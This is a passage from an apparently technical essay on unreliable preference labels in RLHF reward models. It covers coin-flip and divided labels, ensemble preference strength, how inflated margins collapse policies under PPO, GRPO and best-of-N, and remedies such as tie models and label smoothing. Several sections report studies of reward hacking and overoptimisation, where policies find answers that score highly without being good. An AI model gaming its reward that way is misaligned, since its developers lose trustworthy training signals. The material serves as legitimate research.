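Repeating the question is easier with an AI judge, which has no memory of its previous run unless someone supplies it. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that when two answers differ only subtly, GPT-4 may pick each about half the time over repeated trials. Such a split is good evidence that GPT-4 has no clear preference, but weaker evidence that people have none, since they may care about a difference that doesn't affect GPT-4's choice.

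### Asking for reasons

Annotators' explanations can also help separate wrong labels from real disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested a two-round method on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. An annotator who rejects their own explanation probably mislabelled the item. If other annotators accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the disagreement is more likely to be legitimate.

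Asking annotators to explain their choices could expose wrong preference labels, but it is a poor test for coin flips, because people can give reasons for choices they never made. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants chose between AI answers and then justified their choices. The page showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected 200 times, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

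The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close or divisive. People might notice more swaps on clear pairs. The justification page also showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to spot. Even so, a fluent justification is weak evidence that the annotator had a preference.

### What annotators disagree about

Reading the pairs gives some idea of how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as divided (11% and 15% sharply so) and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

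| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

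An underspecified prompt has several valid readings. For example, when two models were asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The last category covers mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, rather than mistakes in the labelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

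They read few pairs by hand. They developed the categories on 100 divided pairs from each dataset, and three of them classified 50 more from each to check their agreement. It was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58. If the 38% for verbosity comes from 100 pairs, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

A larger problem is that almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible cause even for a disagreement that arose by chance. If four annotators chose at random and each independently marked the choice as significant 20% of the time, about 52% of pairs would meet the rule for divided pairs, and about 10% would have a significant preference on each side. The taxonomy shows what annotators could reasonably disagree about, but testing whether they would disagree in the same way a week later requires having them label the same pairs again.

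Yeh and colleagues did a similar analysis on part of HH-RLHF. They had the pairs relabelled, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and identified six sources of unreliable labels. The last column of the table gives the kind of label each source would most plausibly produce.

| Source | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs judged "both are bad" | Likely kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
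| Labelling mistake | 2% | 0% | Wrong |
| Subjective question, too little context | 28% | 0% | Divided or coin flip |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% | Divided |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% | Divided or coin flip |
| Both answers harmful | 0% | 39% | Coin flip |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 4% | 36% | Coin flip |

In one pair, the user plans to rob a neighbour's house and both answers offer advice. Someone told to pick the less harmful answer has little basis for choosing. Yeh and colleagues argue that without a "both are bad" option, such choices are effectively random.

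The 2% for labelling mistakes covers only the low-agreement group, so it isn't the error rate for all labels. When a label contradicts a clear preference, careful new annotators should agree with one another and reject it. The most obvious mistakes would therefore mostly fall outside the low-agreement group and not be counted.

### Preference strength

Unlike the methods so far, preference strength requires no new work from people, only the existing labels and some computing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, which gives ten margins for every pair. The mean of these margins is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation measures how much the models differ.

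A strongly negative mean margin suggests a wrong label, and a mean near zero suggests a coin flip. The standard deviation helps to interpret a mean near zero. If ten margins are all close to zero, the models score the two answers about equally. If five are +4 and five are −4, the mean is also zero, but the models differ on which answer scores higher.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues checked the human labels on groups of 500 validation pairs against GPT-4. It agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group, so the method clearly separates labels that GPT-4 agrees with from those it doesn't. With 500 pairs, 54.4% is barely distinguishable from 50%. This is consistent with most of the labels near zero being coin flips, but difficult pairs with correct labels could give the same result. In the lowest group,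 GPT-4 still agreed with 82 labels, so a developer who treated all 500 as wrong would, by GPT-4's judgement, be mistaken about one in six.

The main weakness is that, on the training set, the models evaluate the same labels they were trained on. Memorising a label raises the margin in favour of the answer it marks as preferred. Suppose a wrongly labelled pair would have a margin of −2 under a model that wasn't trained on it. If training on the label adds 2, the margin becomes zero and the pair looks like a coin flip. Memorising the label of a coin-flip pair can likewise make it look like a clear preference.

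The GPT-4 check doesn't test for this, because the ten models had not trained on the validation pairs. A developer could avoid the problem by training each model on part of the data and using it to judge only the rest. Verhoeven and colleagues used such a split to measure memorisation.

Holding pairs out doesn't remove biases that occur throughout the dataset. If annotators usually favour long answers, all ten models may learn to do so, and a correct label for a short answer will then get a negative strength. The ten strengths will also be similar, because the models differ only in the order of their training data, so a small standard deviation doesn't mean that ten independent estimates agree.

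Preference strength is also poor at detecting pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as confident on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. If 70% of people firmly prefer B and the only recorded label comes from someone in the other 30%, the models may well score B higher. The pair then gets a negative strength and looks like a wrong label, even though the label matches the annotator's actual preference.

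### A worked decision for one pair

In an HH-RLHF pair about an outdoor running routine, both answers reply with nearly the same question. The pair's preference strength, which is its mean margin across ten reward models, was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22. These margins make a coin flip likely but don't prove it. A clearly wrong label would normally have a negative margin, but the ten models were trained on this label, which may have raised a negative margin to about zero.

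Suppose the developer now asks 12 new people to choose, and 7 pick the labelled winner. If the label were wrong and people chose the other answer 90% of the time, the probability of this result would be about 0.00005. On a coin-flip pair it would be 0.19. This practically rules out a wrong label, but it doesn't distinguish a coin-flip pair from two equal camps, which would also produce this result with a probability of 0.19.

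A week later, the same 12 people choose again with the order of the answers reversed, and 6 of them change their minds. If each choice is a coin flip, the probability of exactly six changes is 0.23. If the people are split into firm camps and choose their own camp's answer 90% of the time, each person changes with probability 0.18, and the probability of exactly six changes is about 0.01. Six changes are therefore about 24 times as likely with coin flips as with firm camps. If only two people had changed, that result would have been 18 times as likely with firm camps as with coin flips.

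Saravanan and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. In the first round, 53% of the possible pairs of people disagreed, and 50% of people later contradicted themselves, so the estimate of τ is 0.06. Finally, the developer offers a tie option, and 9 of the 12 people say the answers are about the same. The label is therefore a coin flip, mainly because people were forced to choose. The original annotator made no mistake, and the correct margin is close to zero, as the ten models' margins already were.

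## What happens when a policy is trained against the inflated margins?

Training a language model on a reward model's scores can make it almost always choose one of two equally good answers, even when the spurious margin between them is modest. Some training methods use the size of the margin and others use only its sign, so the damage from inflated margins depends on the method.

The policy is the language model being trained. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy mostly writes new answers, so a margin that the reward model has memorised for one training pair affects the policy's training only if it carries over to other text.

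Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the policy's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

### From a margin to odds

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

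log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, π(y) is its final probability and r(y) is its score. Subtracting this equation for answer B from the one for answer A removes the constant. With m as the reward margin of A over B, the final odds are

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^(m/β).

If the two answers start out equally likely, a reward margin of m moves the odds to e^(m/β) in favor of the higher-scored one. Suppose the list and the prose about *Oliver Twist* are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model gives the list a spurious margin of 2. With β = 0.5, the final odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the policy writes the list 98% of the time. The correct margin of zero would have left the odds at 1 to 1.

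| Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 72 billion to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 485 million to 1 | over 10⁴³ to 1 |

When the KL penalty is weak, a margin of 0.1 is enough to make the policy pick the higher-scoring answer almost every time. If the two answers start out equally likely, always picking that one adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.02 that is a penalty of 0.014, while the average score rises by 0.05.

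If β = 1 and the starting odds are even, the trained policy picks A exactly as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the two rates differ when the starting odds are uneven. If the policy initially picks A 20% of the time and the reward model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, the trained policy picks A 27% of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't remove the bias.

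The formula describes a policy that has finished training, but real runs stop earlier. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly with training time under idealised learning without a penalty. In the simplest such model, they change at a rate equal to the margin m, so after training time t the odds are e^(mt), the same as for a fully trained policy with a penalty of β = 1/t. A margin of 2 produces odds of 55 to 1 at t = 2, while a margin of 0.1 takes until t = 40. In a short run, an inflated margin can therefore make the policy collapse onto one answer when a smaller margin would not.

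Tripling every margin has the same effect as dividing β by three, so a developer can undo uniform inflation by raising β, just as a temperature can correct uniform overconfidence. Neither adjustment helps when only the coin-flip pairs have inflated margins, because each rescales all pairs by the same factor.

### Picking the best of N answers

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a margin of 0.001 has the same effect as a margin of 10.

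This makes best-of-N insensitive to uniform inflation, but best-of-N still reduces variety. If each sample is equally likely to be the list or the prose, and the list scores slightly higher, the developer gets the prose only when all N samples are prose. At N = 6, that happens one time in 64, so the odds are 63 to 1 for the list. Six samples therefore remove as much variety as a margin of 2 does at β = 0.5, however small the margin between the two answers.

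### Normalised rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is now a standard alternative to PPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses it with preference reward models on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

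Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two, the advantages before this division are m/2 and −m/2, and the standard deviation is |m|/2, so the division leaves only +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the update then depends on which answer scored higher, but not on the size of the margin.

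Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. A group contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average push towards A is p(1 − p). The KL penalty pushes back with strength βp(1 − p) times the change in the log-odds. The two balance when the log-odds have changed by 1/β, so even starting odds become e^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.5 that is 7.4 to 1, whether the margin was 0.01 or 10. GRPO's own penalty has a slightly different form, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the final policy under it doesn't follow the exponential rule either.

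Normalisation thus limits the influence of an inflated margin but magnifies a tiny one. Even when a reward model correctly scores two answers almost equally, a difference of 0.01 between them produces a full-sized update. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this problem "illusory advantage" in image generators. When all the images in a group had nearly the same score, normalisation exaggerated the differences, and the generator learned to exploit noise in the reward.

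*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem in a recommendation system whose rewards were shares of people's votes. With 40 voters, an item named by one person could produce the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run diverged, its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run with a control on length trained normally, so divergence is a worst case. Dividing by a single scale for the whole batch avoids the problem, but it preserves the relative size of the margins, including any inflation on coin-flip pairs.

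### Worse answers or less variety

If the list and the prose are equally good, a policy that always writes the list gives each user an answer as good as before. But its answers vary less, which matters to someone who asks for ten different openings to a story. The harm is greater when users are divided over the pair, because everyone who firmly prefers the prose now gets the list.

Loss of variety is also weak evidence of inflated margins. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective favours a narrow range of answers by construction. They note that at a β of 0.001, tiny differences in reward leave effectively one solution. When rewards are exactly equal, the KL penalty keeps answers in their starting proportions, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves,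 so a correct margin of zero preserves the starting model's variety but can't add to it. Without the penalty, policies often collapse even when several outcomes have equal rewards.

Answers get worse when a spurious margin outweighs a real one. Suppose a correct answer should score 1 point higher than a wrong one, but the wrong answer has more exclamation marks. If the reward model adds a spurious 0.5 for those, the correct answer still leads by 0.5, and both best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour it. If the model adds 4, the wrong answer leads by 3. Best-of-N then returns the wrong answer whenever it is in the sample, and at β = 0.5 the trained policy favours it by 403 to 1. Uneven inflation can harm best-of-N too, because it can change the order of the scores.

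### Hard labels under PPO

Researchers usually test whether answers get worse by scoring them with a separate, often larger "gold" reward model instead of using human raters. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score keeps rising on the reward model it trains against while its gold score falls.

Fang and colleagues used their 3-billion-parameter soft-label and hard-label reward models, trained on MultiPref, to improve a 1-billion-parameter policy. The two reward models performed similarly in best-of-N with up to 64 samples. Under PPO with β = 0.02, the policy trained on the hard-label model's scores quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score highly without being good.

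This is what we would expect if larger margins were the problem, since the hard-label model had larger margins and best-of-N doesn't depend on their size. Differences in accuracy don't clearly explain it, because the hard-label model was more accurate on RewardBench but less accurate on PPE, where it matched 57.1% of the votes and the soft-label model matched 59.3%.

A third reward model, which predicts a variance as well as a score, also led to a quick decline under PPO. Doubling all of its scores and standard deviations would leave its predicted preferences unchanged, so preference data alone can't determine the scale of its scores. The scale may therefore have been too large for the chosen β here too, although Fang and colleagues did not test that.

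Best-of-N also changes the policy much less than a long PPO run can. Its KL divergence is usually calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 3.2 at N = 64. The hard-label model might have failed in best-of-N too if the sample had been large enough to include the unusual answers that PPO finds. Repeating the PPO run with a higher β for the hard-label model, to offset its larger margins, would help separate the two explanations. If the policy still got worse, the cause would be which answers the model scored highest rather than the overall size of its margins.

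Even a clear result would not isolate coin flips, because the training data left out evenly split pairs and included divided ones.

### Added label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped a random 25% of the training labels, on both clear and close pairs, which is equivalent to replacing half of all the labels with coin flips. They trained reward models for five epochs, then used them to optimize a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

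With these noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation under PPO, and this considerably reduced the policy's final gold score. Cautious ways of combining five reward models prevented overoptimisation with β = 0.01. Overoptimisation also occurred without added noise, so random labels are not its only cause.

Noise also harmed best-of-N. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe unless they added label noise. The cautious combinations of five reward models improved on the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Best-of-N ignores the size of margins, so the noise must have changed how the reward models ranked answers.

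Larger margins overall probably don't explain the PPO result either. With 25% of labels flipped, the ideal margin can't exceed 1.1 on any pair. But the noisy labels made the five reward models disagree much more about the policy's answers. These models had trained on the same data, in different orders and with different starting weights in the last layer. Random labels apparently made the scores less reliable on new text. Some of the disagreement may be in the level of the scores and not the margins, which would make it harmless.

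Zhu and colleagues used simulated labels that are closer to real coin flips. When they trained a policy with PPO on the ordinary reward model's scores, it began to overoptimise within a few thousand steps. With their smoothed labels, the gold score kept rising. The ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation even though they had chosen the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping did not prevent it.

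### PPO without a penalty

Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed the KL penalty to isolate the reward model's effect on training. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated widely. The perplexity of the policy's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, also became unstable. With three reward models trained on corrected labels, the KL divergence rose steadily and the perplexity stayed fairly stable. A fourth model, which kept the original labels and only added a term for preference strength to the loss, was as unstable as the ordinary one.

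The corrections flipped or softened labels that appeared to be wrong, especially those with negative preference strength, so the comparison is stronger evidence about wrong labels than about coin flips. A fast-rising KL divergence doesn't show that answers are getting worse, and it could partly reflect the different scales of the reward models' scores. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, which is a more direct test, and found that the corrected labels led to a clear improvement on harmful prompts but a smaller one on ordinary requests for help.

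### Who judged the answers

None of these four comparisons had people judge the final answers.

| Study | Source of the training labels | Judge of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | People's votes in MultiPref | UltraRM-13b, a reward model with 13 billion parameters |
| Coste and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter reward model, with 25% of labels flipped | The same 7-billion-parameter model |
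| Zhu and colleagues | A 6-billion-parameter reward model, with random choices on close pairs | The same 6-billion-parameter model |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | People's choices in HH-RLHF, some of them corrected | GPT-4 |

When the same gold model supplies the labels and scores the answers, a falling gold score means that the policy has moved away from the preferences behind the labels. Fang and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their labels came from people, while UltraRM-13b was trained on AI models' preferences in UltraFeedback. A policy could lose gold score by moving towards answers that people prefer but UltraRM-13b scores lower. However, the soft-label and hard-label models were trained on the same people's preferences, so this mismatch alone is unlikely to explain why only the hard-label policy's score fell so quickly.

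An average gold score also can't detect a loss of variety among equally good answers, because it stays the same if the policy writes only one of them. Measuring that loss would require sampling many answers to each prompt before and after training and comparing the number of distinct kinds.

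## Which changes to the labels, the loss or the training help?

A coin-flip pair reliably ends up with a margin near zero only if the data mark it as even, through a tie or a split vote. Most changes to the loss or the training schedule can't separate coin-flip pairs from clear ones, because a single label looks the same on either. These changes either let the margins on both kinds of pair grow without limit or restrain both. We can therefore judge a remedy by the margin it makes optimal for a coin-flip pair and by its effect on clear pairs.

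### Split votes and ties

If a developer keeps every vote on a pair, either as separate examples or as a soft label, the optimal margin is zero after an even split and 2.2 after a 9-to-1 split. On MultiPref, keeping every vote removed nearly all of the 10 points of overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found after training on majority votes. But five votes per pair cost five times as much as one, so the same budget covers only a fifth as many pairs.

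A small panel can still agree unanimously by chance, which makes the optimal margin infinite again. Adding half a vote to each side keeps it finite. A single label then becomes a target of 75%, with an optimal margin of 1.1. Ten unanimous votes give a margin of 3.0, and an even split still gives zero.

A tie option is cheaper because it needs only one annotator to mark a pair as even. The developer trains on tied pairs with a soft label of 0.5, as Cohere did with its reliable ties. The optimal reward margin for those pairs is then zero, and clear pairs keep their own labels.

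Some annotators will call a tie when they have a slight preference. If 60% of people would choose A when pressed, a target of 50% raises the expected cross-entropy by only 0.02, while a margin of 4 in favor of A raises it by 0.95. But a tie label doesn't record which answer is preferred, and best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the answers.

### Models that predict ties

Two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model treat a tie as a third outcome. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. With ν = e^α and m as the margin of A over B, their model gives

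P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α).

In 1970, Davidson instead kept the odds of winning to losing at e^m, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−m + 2ν e^(−m/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) × P(A wins).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, extended DPO with two models that allow ties. They set the tie parameter ν to 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that two equally good answers have a 50% chance of a tie.

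| Margin of A | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

In both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's, a recorded tie has an optimal margin of zero. At a margin of 2, a tie pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.67 in Rao and Kupper's model and 0.23 in Davidson's. The optimal margin for a recorded win is still infinite, so neither model helps when the interface forces the annotator to record a coin flip as a win.

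Chen and colleagues tested the models on translation. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary DPO can't use ties, so for DPO the version with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the margins on held-out pairs, with DPO's β at 0.1.

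| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Adding hard-labelled ties to ordinary DPO shrank the margins on clear and tied pairs by about the same factor, much as a higher temperature would. The tie models separated the two kinds of pairs. The ratio of the average margin on clear pairs to the standard deviation of the margins on tied pairs was more than 2 for the tie models and about 0.5 for ordinary DPO.

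Adding ties with hard labels also made ordinary DPO's translations worse at almost every distance from the starting model. Either tie model restored quality to about the level of training on clear pairs alone, and the policy moved less from the starting model. The ties improved the margins but didn't raise the best translation quality. The experiment used an automatic metric instead of annotators and took its margins from DPO policies, so a separate reward model trained on human ties might behave differently.

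*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the idea to a video reward model. It reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable margins between tied clips, while a loss that accounts for ties keeps those margins near zero. If the tie parameter in that loss, which is set to 5, plays the same role as Rao and Kupper's ν, the probability of a tie between evenly matched clips is two-thirds.

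### Dropping close pairs

Dropping a coin-flip pair removes its effect on training. The loss then sets no optimal margin between the pair's two answers, so the model scores them based on what it has learned from other pairs.

Dropping close pairs from the training data can leave the margins on such pairs very large. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on clear pairs gave most held-out ties a probability near 0 or 1, since its training data had no pairs that called for a probability near 0.5. Developers drop close pairs anyway because this can improve the policy. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar quality before DPO.

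Filtering also discards useful information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical information in one label about the size of the margin is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.018 for a pair with a margin of 4. A label on an even pair is therefore about 14 times as informative about the margin, if the model can average it with labels on similar pairs. A developer who drops these labels can still learn which features matter, but loses much of the evidence about how much they matter.

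Filters based on disagreement can remove a large part of a dataset. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study. Dropping every pair on which annotators disagreed would remove 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref.

### Relabelling by preference strength

Developers who have one label per pair can use an ensemble of reward models to decide which labels to change. Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped labels with low preference strength. Flipping can correct a wrong label, but it doesn't help with a coin-flip label, because the new label is just as hard as the old one and the optimal margin is still infinite, with the opposite sign.

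When reward models were retrained on the two weakest tenths of HH-RLHF with the labels reversed, their validation accuracy rose from below 50% to above it. This was almost bound to happen, because negating every score of a model that fits the original labels gives one that fits the reversed labels equally well, and turns an accuracy of 40% into 60%. The result confirms that these labels conflict with the patterns in the validation set, but it doesn't show that every original label was wrong.

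Softening the labels is better suited to coin flips. In the conference version, Wang, Zheng and colleagues replace the hard label with a target of σ(μ), where μ is the pair's preference strength. This makes μ the optimal margin. The pair about an outdoor running routine has a strength of 0.003, so its target is 50.1%. The pair in which "That's a tough one" beat a paragraph of study advice has a strength of −5.9, so its target is 0.3%, which reverses the label. The pair with the refusal to reveal a singer's address has a strength of 9.2 and a target of 99.99%, so its label barely changes.

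Training a new model on the ensemble's preference strengths gives each pair its own finite optimum, which is unusual among the remedies that need no new human labels. However, the optimum is only as accurate as the ensemble. If memorisation has raised a coin-flip pair's strength to 1, the new model trains towards a 73% preference when the true one is 50%. Training the ten models also takes about ten times as much compute as training one.

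Soft labels can also help on clear pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that soft labels considerably improved validation accuracy on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where hard labels had led to overfitting.

Relabelling data to match model predictions can erase minority views. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer concise answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and the dataset has one label for each of many similar pairs. The correct pooled margin is 0.85. An ensemble will learn to favour concise answers and give the minority's labels a negative strength. If the developer flips or drops those labels, the remaining data are unanimous and the optimal margin becomes infinite. A model trained on the cleaned dataset will be more confident than one trained on the original, but will represent the population's preferences less accurately.

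### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives every labelled winner a target of 1 − a instead of 1. With one label on the pair, the optimal margin is

m = log((1 − a) / a),

which is 4.6 for a = 0.01, 2.2 for a = 0.1 and 1.4 for a = 0.2. The formula has no term for the true preference. At a = 0.1, the model therefore trains towards 90% confidence on a coin flip and also on a pair where 99% of people agree, whose correct margin is 4.6.

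When a pair has many votes, smoothing keeps the optimal margin at zero for an even split but shrinks it for real preferences. A 95% majority becomes a target of 86%, which lowers the optimal margin from 2.9 to 1.8.

Smoothing the labels with parameter a gives the same expected loss as flipping each label at random with probability a. Shen and colleagues roughly halved a reward model's calibration error by flipping 30% of its labels. Smoothing with a = 0.3 should shrink the margins just as much without adding randomness, so it is a better way to make the same correction.

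A finite optimum on the training pairs doesn't guarantee small margins on other pairs. In the earlier example of two contradictory pairs that differ slightly in exclamation marks, giving each labelled winner a margin of 2.2 requires a weight of 22 on the exclamation-mark feature. A new pair that differs by 1 in that feature then gets a margin of 22. Smoothing caps what the model gains from memorising a label, but a penalty on large weights is still useful.

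### Margin terms and weights

Some losses use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer. For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a fixed amount c from the reward margin inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(m − c).

Afsharrad and colleagues report that c ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the ordinary loss by a weight of 3, 2 or 1. Both losses keep falling as the margin m rises, so the optimal margin is still infinite. They only change how fast the margin grows.

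The table follows a single label in the simplified setting used earlier, where t is the training time and the margin starts at zero.

| Loss | Push at a margin of 0 | Margin at t = 10 | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 2.2 | Infinite |
| Margin term of 3 | 0.95 | 4.7 | Infinite |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 3.3 | Infinite |

A coin-flip pair will usually have the weakest rating, where the margin term is 0 or the weight is 1. Its loss is then the ordinary one, so its margin still reaches 2.2. The contrast improves because the clear pairs pull ahead by 2.5 or 1.1. The probabilities for clear pairs may become too high, since the amount added depends on a number the developer picked rather than on how often people agree.

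Wang, Zheng and colleagues replace c with preference strength, which can vary continuously between pairs. (Both versions of the paper print this term outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training.) A coin-flip pair with a strength near zero again gets the ordinary loss.

Turning the ratings into soft labels changes the optimum. Afsharrad and colleagues give an example with four levels of preference, whose targets are 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. The optimal margins are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so a coin-flip pair with the weakest rating is only 0.6 away from its correct margin of 0.

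### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing such numbers by hand, because their model learns the thresholds between its seven ratings. If a rating's range runs from a lower threshold L to an upper threshold U, its probability is

P(rating) = σ(U − m) − σ(L − m).

With only three ratings (loss, tie and win) and symmetric thresholds, this is Rao and Kupper's model.

If the thresholds are fixed, the optimal margin for a label is the midpoint of its range. With positive thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the optimal margin would be 0 for a tie, 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". Only the strongest rating would have an infinite optimum, because its range has no upper end. A coin flip that an annotator recorded as a slight preference therefore gets a small, finite margin, while the margins of clear pairs can still grow.

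The thresholds need a penalty. Without one, if a model can place every training pair in the correct range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps lowering the loss, so there is no finite solution.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared losses on three base models and two datasets, training for eight epochs each time. On average over the six combinations, learned thresholds that are symmetric around zero performed best, by a modest margin.

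| Loss | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight by strength | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label by strength | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds came first in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, and soft labels came first in one of the others despite having the lowest average.

Learned thresholds left 282 wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They cut the average margin on those pairs by a much larger proportion, from 3.8 to 0.5, and no wrongly ranked pair had a margin above 2.5. Some of the drop in margin may be a change of scale, since the penalty keeps all the rewards small, and dividing every margin by 8 would also have shrunk the errors. Comparing the margins on correctly ranked pairs would help to settle this.

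Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model worked badly. On 448 test pairs, three models trained with the other losses predicted the exact rating 11 to 16% of the time, about as often as guessing among seven ratings would. Training the thresholds and rewards together raised exact matches to 30% and put 72.5% of predictions within one level of the annotators' rating.

### Early stopping and iterative data smoothing

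Training for one epoch changes no optimum. It only stops the margins earlier, on coin-flip pairs and clear pairs alike.

Iterative data smoothing, from Zhu and colleagues, lets training continue by changing the labels as it goes. After each epoch, the developer replaces each label y with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

y ← (1 − β) y + β σ(m).

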